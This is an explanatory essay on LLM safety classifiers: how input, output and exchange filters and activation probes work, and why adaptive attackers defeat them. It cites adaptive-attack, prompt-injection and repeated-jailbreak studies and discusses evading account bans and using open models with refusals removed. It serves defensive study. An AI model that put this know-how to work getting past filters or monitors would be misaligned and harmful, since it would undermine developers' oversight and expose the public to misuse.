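# Why safety classifiers are hard to defend against determined attackers

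## What a safety classifier does

A safety classifier, or filter, is a model that labels the text going into or coming out of a large language model as allowed or not allowed, so that the surrounding system can block disallowed text. Companies that sell access to language models use these filters because the models can provide information that could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and training a model to decline harmful requests has not been enough. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help its developer wants withheld. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test in which the company's model Claude, with no filter attached, refused 14% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts.

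By late 2026, filters are standard on the most capable models. Anthropic runs them on every user request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and OpenAI runs its own on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

### One request, start to finish

A student, a vet and someone planning harm would all use the same words to ask Claude Fable 5 how to grow a particular bacterium in a flask.

In the input check, a classifier scores the prompt before the language model starts writing, and if the score is too high, the model never starts. Otherwise, the model may still decline to answer because its developer trained it to. If it does answer, an output check runs as it writes. Language models write in tokens, which are fragments about the length of a short word, and most products show the tokens as they appear. Waiting for the full answer before checking it would leave the user looking at a blank screen, so the classifier scores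 the unfinished answer repeatedly, and the system cuts the answer off if a score is too high.

After a block, the user may get a plain refusal or be transferred to another model. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, says a refusal can arrive before any output or partway through an answer, and usually names a policy area such as biology or cyber. Flagged biology requests to Fable 5 go to Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes as capable but less able to help a malicious user in that field. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* sets out a similar arrangement from early 2026, in which suspicious traffic moves from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that if Claude users turn off the automatic transfer, a flagged message pauses the conversation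 until they edit it or choose a weaker model themselves.

When a classifier flags a harmless request by mistake, transferring the request to another model does less harm than refusing it. The student still gets a decent answer about the bacterium, just not from the best model available. The developer can therefore flag more broadly than it could if every flag led to a refusal.

A safety classifier is one component of a larger system, and the rest of that system can fail even when the classifier works. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that one apparent defeat of the filter was caused by a fault in the deployment code. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but the system then sent up to 128 more tokens.

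### Where the judgement happens

A model's trained refusals come from its weights, the learned numbers that determine everything it writes, and no separate system checks the request. The model decides whether to answer by reading the same prompt that argues for an answer, which is roughly why clever framing can succeed. OpenAI measures these refusals on their own by running the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) without the full set of production safeguards. Refusals can improve a good deal between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

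Separate classifiers, rather than the model writing the answer, determine what gets blocked. The 2025 system of Sharma and colleagues used two fine-tuned language models as classifiers. The input classifier scored only the prompt, and the output classifier scored only the answer. The input classifier learned to block harmful questions, as well as prompts that tried to set up a code so that only someone with the prompt could understand the answer.

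An exchange classifier judges a model's answer together with the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the earlier separate prompt and answer classifiers with a single exchange classifier, because attackers had learned to hide harm so that it was visible only when the prompt and answer were read together. The new classifier first assesses the prompt, then scores the answer alongside it, a batch of tokens at a time.

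The classifier that needs the least computation is a linear probe, which uses the internal state of the model it guards. As that model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues count about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

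Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also claims that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can steer what a model writes more easily than what it represents internally. That may be right, but the paper's evidence is only that, on a set of human-written attacks, the scores of the probe and an external classifier agreed less than those of two external classifiers. This is a good reason to use a probe and a classifier together, but it doesn't establish how well a probe would resist attacks aimed at it.

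Anthropic's January 2026 system uses both a probe and an exchange classifier. The probe scores every exchange and sends those above a first threshold to the classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent on about 5.5% of exchanges. Users see no sign that an exchange has been sent on, so the probe can have more false positives than would be acceptable in a filter that can refuse requests.

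### From a score to a decision

A classifier's output is a number, and somebody has to decide how high is too high. That cut-off is the threshold.

For an output classifier that works token by token, write t₁, …, tₖ for the tokens so far, and let y = 1 if the complete answer is harmful. The classifier estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ) = σ(zₖ),

where zₖ is a raw score and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The system stops the answer at the first token where p exceeds the threshold. Since it can't take back a stop, the highest score anywhere in the answer decides the outcome.

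Twenty tokens into an answer of several hundred, the classifier has to predict whether the whole answer will be harmful. Sharma and colleagues trained for this by penalising the gap between the prediction and the final label at every token position. Cunningham and colleagues describe a problem with treating all positions alike. If two answers share an innocent opening and one later turns harmful, training pushes the estimate for that opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. They therefore trained their probes with most weight on the positions where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged the raw score over 16 tokens, so that a single spike would not cause a harmless answer to be flagged.

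A classifier can make two kinds of error. Anthropic defines a false positive as the classifier firing on content outside the scope of its rules, and a false negative as the classifier missing content within that scope. If the question about the bacterium scores 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 lets it through and a threshold of 0.2 blocks it. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, so reducing both kinds of error requires a better classifier that gives different scores.

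Developers choose a target rate for one kind of error and accept the resulting rate of the other. For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For the first stage of a two-stage system, they instead chose a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal collection.

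Some false positives are deliberate. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries, including many that were almost certainly benign. It calls these probably harmless but blocked requests a safety margin. In August 2026 it narrowed the margin with a retrained classifier, which cut biology transfers by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests.

The written rules define what counts as a false positive or a false negative, regardless of who is asking. Fable 5's rules cover dual-use biology, so when a virologist with an honest research question gets Opus 5 instead, the classifier has worked as designed and the case isn't a false positive. A classifier can therefore have a low false-positive rate and still frustrate many scientists.

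### Training from written rules

A classifier needs examples of what to block, and real ones are scarce and unpleasant to collect. Sharma and colleagues made their examples from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary English that describes permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. In the paper's chemical-weapons example, the rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

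From the constitution to a working filter the steps run as follows:

- A language model that Anthropic has trained to be helpful, without the usual training to avoid harm, writes queries across all the categories. It then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slip in.
- Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
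- A model prompted with descriptions of known jailbreak techniques invents further attacks, some of them spread over several turns of conversation.
- The researchers add a pool of harmless queries from contractors, to hold down false positives, and fine-tune the classifiers on the whole collection.

The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because without them a classifier can learn to flag chemistry in general, including homework questions.

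This method's main advantage is that developers can update the classifier quickly. When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 update to the biology filter. The method's weakness also comes from the examples, which cover only the harms that somebody wrote down and the disguises that a person or model thought to imitate.

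### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined "prompt injection", objected to this, and the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his distinction. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application built on a model by mixing untrusted text into the developer's trusted prompt.

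The safety classifiers described here mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and wants help that the developer has ruled out. In a typical prompt injection, the user is the victim. They ask an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page contains hidden instructions to do something else, such as forwarding their email. OpenAI tests for the two separately, though it also uses the term "direct" prompt injection when a user tries to override an application's standing instructions.

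### What the attacker can see

How hard a filter is to beat depends heavily on what an attacker sees after a failed attempt. Attackers can have three broad levels of access.

- **Full access to the weights.** The attacker has a copy of the classifier. They can calculate which change to a prompt would lower its score fastest, and can practise in private for as long as they like. (Someone who has the weights of the guarded language model too has no need to beat the filter. They can run the model without it.)
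- **Black-box access with scores.** The attacker can only send inputs, but each one returns a number. If a change of wording moves the score from 0.9 to 0.8, it was a step in the right direction.
- **Black-box access with decisions only.** The attacker learns that the system blocked the request, or that it didn't. A near miss looks the same as a hopeless attempt.

Commercial systems are close to the last of these. When Anthropic's interface refuses a request, it returns a category but no score. This reveals a little more than a single bit of information, because the category shows which policy area triggered the block, and an answer cut off in the middle shows roughly where the flagged content began. Anthropic also charges for some refused requests, including those about biology, expressly to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

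Even an attacker who sees the least can send a prompt, see it fail, and keep changing it until one version works. Ordinary users don't do this, so a filter's accuracy on their traffic is a poor guide to how well it will stop someone who does. Anthropic's first classifiers cut the success rate of those 10,000 test jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack a system of the same design for a week, and by the end one entry had produced a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The questions are how a filter that accurate can still fail against a determined attacker, and how much those failures matter.

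## Average accuracy and worst-case robustness

A claim that a filter stops 95% of attacks describes an average over some collection of attacks. An attacker needs only one attack that works, and can try attacks that are not in the collection.

### Two measures of failure

Take a filter that reads prompts. Write x for a prompt, y for its true label (1 if harmful, 0 if harmless) and f(x) for the filter's decision (1 to block, 0 to allow). The filter's average error is

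R(f) = E[1{f(x) ≠ y}],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over prompts drawn from some distribution, such as a month of ordinary traffic. A filter that is 99.9% accurate has an R(f) of 0.001.

By the simplest definition of worst-case failure, the filter fails if there is any prompt x with y = 1 and f(x) = 0. This definition does not depend on the distribution of prompts, because an attacker can deliberately type a prompt that would rarely occur by chance.

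Probably every filter in use would fail a test that strict, so a graded version is more useful. Suppose the attacker has a list of harmful questions. For each question q, let V(q) be the set of all prompts, however oddly worded, that would get the model to answer it. Then

W(f) = E[max 1{f(x) = 0}],

where the maximum runs over every x in V(q) and the average runs over the questions. In words, W(f) is the share of questions for which at least one wording gets past the filter. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines the "robust risk" of an image classifier in the same way, except that the attacker there can use any image within a fixed distance of an original picture.

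A test set might contain 5,000 harmless prompts and 5,000 harmful ones, with a different question in each harmful prompt. Suppose the filter makes ten mistakes, so it is 99.9% accurate. All ten are harmful prompts in the same unusual format, which the filter always lets through. An attacker who notices this can put the other 4,990 harmful questions into that format, and the model will answer all of them if it can still parse them. R(f) is 0.1% and W(f) is 100%. Deleting the ten prompts from the test set would raise the measured accuracy to 100% without changing W(f).

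The example is contrived, and a real filter may have no single blind spot that covers everything. But the universal jailbreak from Anthropic's 2025 public challenge exploited roughly this kind of blind spot.

W(f) is not useful on its own either, because a filter that blocks every prompt has a perfect W(f) of zero. Tramèr avoids this problem in his definition for detectors by counting any rejection of an ordinary input as an error.

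Improving a classifier's average accuracy need not improve its worst-case performance. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, illustrates this with two hypothetical classifiers, where the one that is more accurate on ordinary data performs worse than the other as attacks get stronger. Tramèr cites a proof that, for certain classification tasks, any sufficiently accurate classifier must have poor worst-case performance, and extends it to detectors. Nobody has shown that filtering harmful prompts is one of these tasks.

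### Spam filters and doctored images

Researchers first learned this from email spam. Simple classifiers caught spam quite well until spammers learned to add innocent words and break up incriminating ones with punctuation. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described the contest as a game between a filter and an adversary and worked out how the adversary should play.

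The spam filter in the model scores each feature of an email, such as the presence of a word, based on how much more often it occurs in spam than in ordinary mail. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the email. The spammer can change features, but every change reduces the email's expected sales, and an email altered too heavily sells nothing. If an email is 3 points over the threshold, the spammer looks for the set of changes that removes at least 3 points with the smallest loss in expected sales, and makes them if that loss is less than the value of a delivered email. The filter's accuracy on email from other senders doesn't affect this decision.

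Dalvi and colleagues then computed the filter's best response to a spammer who plays this way. The resulting filter did much better than an ordinary one in their experiments, but the method assumed that each side knew the other's costs, and a real spammer could study the new filter too. The researchers also explained that methods for data that drift over time don't solve the problem, because those methods treat the drift as independent of the classifier, whereas spammers change their spam in response to the filter.

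Spammers and defenders kept adapting to each other for years. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began putting their message inside an attached picture, where text filters couldn't detect it. Defenders added software to extract the text. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise, and defenders responded by training classifiers on the pictures' visual features.

The problem drew much more attention after two research groups showed, in 2013 and 2014, that small changes to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, could make a neural network mislabel it. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. Attempts to make networks label these pictures correctly mostly failed, and many people turned to detecting and rejecting them instead, which looked easier. The detector worked alongside the image classifier, much as a safety classifier works alongside a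 language model.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten of these detectors. They distinguished three attackers: one who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows its design but has no copy of it, and one who has a full copy.

One of the ten detectors was a network retrained with an extra category for doctored images. On a standard set of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack program at the retrained network, it succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more distortion than before.

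The program adjusts a picture in many small steps to minimise the sum of its distance from the original picture and a penalty. In an ordinary attack, the penalty is lowest when the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants. To attack a classifier and a detector together, the researcher writes a penalty that is lowest when the classifier is wrong and the detector also accepts the picture. Most of the skill lies in writing a penalty that the program can reduce step by step.

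Against an attacker with a full copy of the system, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added only a little, and the other two helped only on simple images. The least effective detectors used a second neural network to spot attacks. This is a bad sign for safety classifiers, which are also neural networks used to protect other neural networks.

The detector that held up best ran the network many times with random parts switched off, and rejected pictures on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the doctored pictures in the first attack that Carlini and Wagner tailored to it. They then worked out why the attack was failing, rewrote its penalty term and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly good defence. They still call this the only one of the ten detectors that wasn't completely broken, because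 on small colour photographs the attack needed about five times as much distortion, although the changes were still too slight to see.

### Why detection is not a shortcut

Tramèr proves that a robust detector would amount to a robust classifier, which researchers already knew to be very hard to build. This suggests that the bad design of early detectors isn't the only reason detectors kept failing.

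Suppose that a detector is robust on a picture up to a distance ε. That means it labels the original correctly, and for any altered version within ε of the original it either gives the correct label or rejects the picture. From this detector one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the picture, which an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2. If the detector gives a label, use that label.
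2. If the detector rejects the picture, search all the pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that one.

The search always finds a picture, because the original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that range the detector never gives a wrong label, so the classifier's answer is correct. Engineers use the same reasoning for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

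This classifier is far too slow to use because it has to search every nearby picture. Tramèr replies that, based on the evidence, robust classifiers seem to be limited by a shortage of training data rather than computing power, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. If he is right, a claim to have built a very robust detector deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have built a very robust classifier.

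Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any in existence. One detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45. The best existing classifier reached 30% at that distance. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the designers had tested their detectors on a few fixed attacks and concluded that they were robust to all attacks.

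The theorem doesn't apply directly to safety classifiers. It needs a measure of distance between inputs, and two prompts that ask for the same harmful thing may not share a single word. Safety classifiers also look for harmful content, whereas these detectors looked for tampering. And a safety classifier can check the model's answer as well as the prompt, an advantage the image detectors lacked. Still, the argument suggests that training a second model to recognise harmful requests under every disguise may not be much easier than training the first to refuse them, which has proved difficult.

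### Adaptive attacks on language-model defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to language models. The team, which also included Tramèr, had researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The computer security conference USENIX Security accepted the paper for 2026.

They complain that people who test defences for language models have forgotten what the image researchers learned. A typical evaluation is a static test, which uses a fixed set of known attacks, or else it runs a standard attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences and acted as adaptive attackers, choosing for each defence the attacks they thought most likely to work. They drew on four families:

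- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to find which changes of wording would help most.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks train a language model to write attacks, rewarding it according to how well each one does.
- Search attacks have a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, over and over.
- Human attackers do the same by hand. Over 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

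All four attack methods repeatedly propose attacks, score them, and use the best ones to make the next round. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, whereas the defences' original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. One model trained to resist prompt injection let through 2% of attacks in a static test and 96% under adaptive search. A defence meant to stop a model from producing harmful text failed on every harmful request in the test.

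Four of the 12 were filters. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant works with simulated office, messaging and travel tools while an attacker hides instructions in the material the assistant reads. The results below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Useful work" is the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed with the filter in place.

| Filter | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Useful work |
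|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Adaptive search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The static test was most misleading for PIGuard, which stopped every fixed attack. PromptGuard and Model Armor stopped few of the fixed attacks, so the static test had already shown that they were weak. PIGuard resisted adaptive search better than the other filters, but with it in place the assistant completed only about half as much of its ordinary work.

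The attack's success rate also depends on the model behind the filter. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in place of Gemini, the search succeeded 75% of the time with no filter, 75% with PromptGuard and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger attack budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

These results are weaker evidence about the filters on a system like Claude Fable 5 than the headline numbers suggest. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are fine-tuned versions of BERT, a small early language model, while Google's Model Armor is proprietary. The PromptGuard model in the human competition has 86 million parameters, whereas large language models have billions. The search program also received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which commercial systems generally don't give attackers. All four tests were of prompt injection,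 which is arguably easier to disguise than a request for help with a weapon, because a hidden instruction to delete a file can look like ordinary office business.

The visible score can't be the whole explanation, though, because contestants in the human competition beat every filter without knowing that a defence might be in place.

On the 29 scenarios that both the people and the search program attacked, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the people, taken together, 100%. This comparison favors the people, because a scenario counted as beaten if any one of them beat it. Up to several hundred people might be trying, while the search had a single run of up to 800 attempts. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The result is therefore good evidence that a crowd will find holes that one run of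 a program misses, but rather weak evidence that a typical expert beats the program.

The competition also provides a real example of the gap between average and worst-case performance. In one scenario, GPT-5 Mini on a low reasoning setting behind PromptGuard stopped 99% of the contestants' submissions. The system was still broken, because the contestants who wrote the successful attacks could use them again.

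### Filters against published jailbreaks

Two months later, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) published much more encouraging results in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They point out that most jailbreak papers test a model alone, although real products usually have filters too. They ran ten published jailbreak methods on 417 harmful prompts, against seven models and six filters. Their "pass rate" is the share of attacks that no input or output check flags, whether or not the model gave a harmful answer. They report that filters brought this rate below 5% in most cases.

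That claim is based on two of the six filters, Meta's Prompt-Guard and OpenAI's o3. The researchers used o3, a general reasoning model, to judge whether text was harmful. The other four filters let far more through. With GPT-4o as the model, the pass rate across jailbreaks ranged from 23% to 50% for OpenAI's moderation service and from 3% to 48% for LlamaGuard, an open filter.

Xin and colleagues also ran the filters on harmless prompts about the same sensitive topics, and Prompt-Guard flagged every one. Its record of catching jailbreaks is therefore very weak evidence that it can recognize them, since a filter that flags everything will catch nearly all jailbreaks. The study also found that at least one filter could detect nearly every jailbreak, but including Prompt-Guard made that result close to inevitable.

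The result for o3 is more impressive. Its pass rates with GPT-4o were between 0% and 4%, and it flagged 14% of the harmless prompts. That rate would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but these prompts were deliberately borderline, and o3 would presumably flag fewer everyday ones. At about a cent per exchange, o3 is expensive for routine use. But its result suggests that, by interpreting what the text means, a capable model can detect jailbreaks that worked on another model.

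### How both results can be true

Xin and colleagues tested ten existing jailbreak methods, mostly designed to get past a model's refusals rather than a filter, and did not adapt them to the filters. Some of the filters may have been trained on similar attacks. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that a limited budget kept them from making extensive attack attempts. They estimated something like R(f) for one distribution of attacks, and the estimate was low for some filters.

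Nasr and colleagues let the attacker see how the defence responded and try again. They were looking for the maximum in W(f), and for most defences they found an attack that worked on nearly every goal. The two studies also used different filters (Meta's Prompt-Guard appears in both, but in different versions) and different kinds of attack, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Even with the same filters and goals, a 5% pass rate for old attacks would be consistent with a 90% success rate for new ones.

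Static tests measure how well a filter stops attackers who copy a jailbreak from a website and give up when it fails, while adaptive tests measure how well it stops attackers who change the wording after each refusal. A good filter will usually stop the first kind, and Nasr and colleagues call filters useful, if limited, because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

One verified attack proves that a version of a filter is insecure, but proving it secure would require showing that no attack exists, and a tester can't try every possible prompt. Even a good evaluation can only, in the words of Nasr and colleagues, "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

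Testing a filter on more prompts doesn't establish that it will withstand an adaptive attacker. If a filter catches all of 3,000 attacks drawn at random from a large collection, the result gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of the attacks in that collection. That bound doesn't apply to attacks outside the collection, which an adaptive attacker will look for.

How much a failed attempt to break a filter shows therefore depends on who tried, how long they spent and what they knew. One of the 12 defences tries to detect prompt injection by running the model a second time on a different task and comparing what it does. On one open model, search succeeded against this defence 76% of the time without any information about it and 95% of the time with a full description. An evaluator who withheld the description would have overstated how well the defence worked.

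A filter that fails the worst-case measure can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how hard it was to beat. W(f) is the same for a filter that takes months of expert work to beat and one that takes an afternoon, but the first is much more useful.

A mathematical proof could rule out every attack within a defined range, which testing can't do. Such proofs exist for image classifiers, but their guarantees are modest. One that Tramèr discusses guarantees the correct label for 39% of a standard set of small photographs, as long as the attacker changes no pixel value by more than 4 steps on a 255-step scale. A similar proof for a safety classifier would require a precise description of every wording that keeps a harmful request harmful, and writing that description would mean solving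 most of the problem the classifier is there to solve.

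## Unequal effort between attacker and defender

A gap in a filter does harm only if somebody finds it and uses it, so a filter's value depends on how much work that takes. The usual argument that the attacker has the easier job has four premises:

- The attacker needs one attack that works, while the developer has to stop them all.
- The attacker acts after the developer has settled on a defence, and can probe it.
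- Failed attempts cost very little.
- Anyone who finds a working attack can use it again and pass it on.

All four are close to the truth when the filter never changes and the attacker wants a single answer, but less so when the developer keeps updating the filter and the attacker needs a lot of help.

### One answer or many

Someone trying to make a weapon would probably need many answers, most of them correct. Suppose the project requires 20 answers, and each requires a separate jailbreak that takes 1,000 attempts on average. The attacker then needs about 20,000 attempts.

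A universal jailbreak removes most of this burden, because the attacker has to find it only once and can then use it to ask all 20 questions. This makes it much more worrying than a trick that gets one bad answer.

The number of answers an attacker needs also affects whether the developer can step in. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rapid Response* that fixing a filter after an attack works best when misuse requires sustained use of the model, because the developer can close the gap before much harm is done. If a few exchanges are enough, the fix comes too late. They add that the developer would get some warning if people tended to try new jailbreaks on mildly harmful requests before dangerous ones.

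### The arithmetic of retries

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 0.1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance rises to 63% at 1,000 attempts, 95% at 3,000, and 99% at 5,000. A filter that cuts p to 0.01% means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. A person typing prompts by hand would probably give up long before the 5,000th, but a program would keep going.

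Real attempts are rarely independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that N attempts count as N only if they are genuinely different, and recommends checking how many distinct responses they produce. Suppose an attacker's 1,000 prompts are 50 trivial rewordings of each of 20 ideas, and the filter treats every rewording of an idea alike. The attacker has then made only 20 independent attempts, and the chance of success is 2%, compared with 63% for 1,000 independent attempts.

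In the extreme case, the attacker sends the same prompt repeatedly. An input classifier normally gives it the same score every time, so resending it doesn't help the attacker get past the classifier. But the language model's answer can change, because the model chooses its words partly at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated harmful requests word for word. The success rate was 100% according to a check that only looked for refusal phrases, and 50% according to an AI judge that read the answers. Even at the lower rate, one refusal doesn't show that a model will always refuse.

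The formula also assumes that every harmful question is equally hard to get answered. Suppose instead that half the questions have a 0.2% chance of being answered per attempt and the other half have no chance. The average is still 0.1%, but the attacker gets answers to 43% of the questions after 1,000 attempts and can never get more than 50%. For any given average, unequal chances make repeated attempts less productive than the formula predicts, because the attacker gets answers to the easy questions early and is left with the hard ones.

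If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success on every question, every further 693 attempts halve the share of questions that remain unanswered. If the chance varies between questions, progress can be much slower. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a model in which the gap between the average success rate and 100% shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. If that power were one half, for example, each halving of the gap would take four times as many attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier jailbreak experiments, although *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the power law is a clean one. Applying a small average success rate to every question can therefore overestimate what repetition achieves against the hardest questions and underestimate how soon it succeeds on the easiest.

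### Learning from failed attempts

Attackers who learn from earlier attempts are more likely to succeed. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 400 attempts is 78%, compared with 33% if p stays at 0.1%.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much an attacker gains from later attempts. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. The defending model does an ordinary office task, such as drafting replies to support tickets or summarising the reviews of a scientific paper, and the attacking model controls part of the material it reads. In the paper-reviewing scenario, the attacker writes the authors' rebuttal to try to get a weak paper accepted. A program checks the defender's output for a specific violation, such as a leaked password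 or an approval that the rules forbid.

Each contest lasts up to 15 rounds and ends at the attacker's first success. The attacker has access to its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the program's feedback, while the defender starts every round afresh, as if a new customer had opened a chat. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles in every combination, with five contests per scenario, for a total of 945 contests. The table shows the share of contests the attacker had won by a given round.

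| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

An evaluator who stopped after one round would have called all three models nearly unbeatable. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so the final row isn't a ceiling either. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues posted with the machine-learning conference ICML gives slightly higher 15-round figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

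The rise could come from learning or from having more attempts. Fifteen independent attempts at the first-round rate of 0.3% would succeed about 5% of the time, well below the actual 11%, but that rate is based on only three wins, too few to be reliable. A separate experiment on three of the scenarios gives better evidence. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same limit of 15 attempts but no memory won none of 36.

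The overall success rate in these results means little, and the difference that memory made is more informative. The benchmark tests prompt injection against models without a separate safety classifier. The attackers also got feedback from the scoring program, which nobody attacking a commercial system would have. And 30 of the 108 wins came from the support-ticket scenario, where the attacker won if a planted referral code appeared in any reply, even one to the attacker's own ticket.

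*BrowseSafe++* (2026) found a much larger effect with more attempts. It tested seven AI agents on 1,024 web-browsing tasks in which a page contained hidden instructions. The original instructions succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise them up to 64 times, the rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five. Many of these successes only altered the agent's answer. Attacks that had to change something in an application succeeded 8% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5.

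Multi-message attacks don't always succeed more often than single-message ones. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports tests by Cisco, a networking company that sells AI security products. For more than half the models, the success rates of the two kinds of attack differed by at least 15 percentage points. But three Amazon models resisted the multi-message attacks better, so a long conversation can apparently sometimes make an attack easier to refuse.

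### What a failure costs the attacker

Failed attacks take little machine time. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a contest lasted under seven minutes on average, and the whole set of 945 produced roughly one success per hour of running time, without a human having to think of the attacks.

An attacker on a commercial service also leaves a record of every failure, so the developer can look for accounts that keep trying and ban them. How well this works depends on connecting the attempts, which a filter that judges one exchange at a time doesn't do. Jain and colleagues tested how much memory helps a defender, again on three scenarios. The attacker won 57% of contests when the defender started afresh each round, but the same attacker won 31% when the defender could remember earlier rounds. With its instructions rewritten to suit a defender with a memory, the attacker won only 15%.

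The models in that experiment could remember a conversation, but a company searching its logs has a harder problem because an attacker can spread attempts over several accounts. Still, the experiment suggests that the attacker's advantage in the main benchmark came partly from a rule that erased the defender's memory.

Another reasonable objection is that most people who might misuse a model lack a red team's skill and patience. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attackers, but there is little evidence on how many would-be misusers give up after a few refusals. It is also becoming easier to have a model supply the skill. The attackers in the benchmark were ordinary commercial models with a set of instructions, although the choice of model mattered a good deal. Opus won 53 of its 315 contests as the attacker, and GPT-5.4 won 17. Jain and colleagues note that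 an attacking model may refuse to write some attacks. A determined person could avoid this by using an open model with its refusals removed.

### Changing the filter during the search

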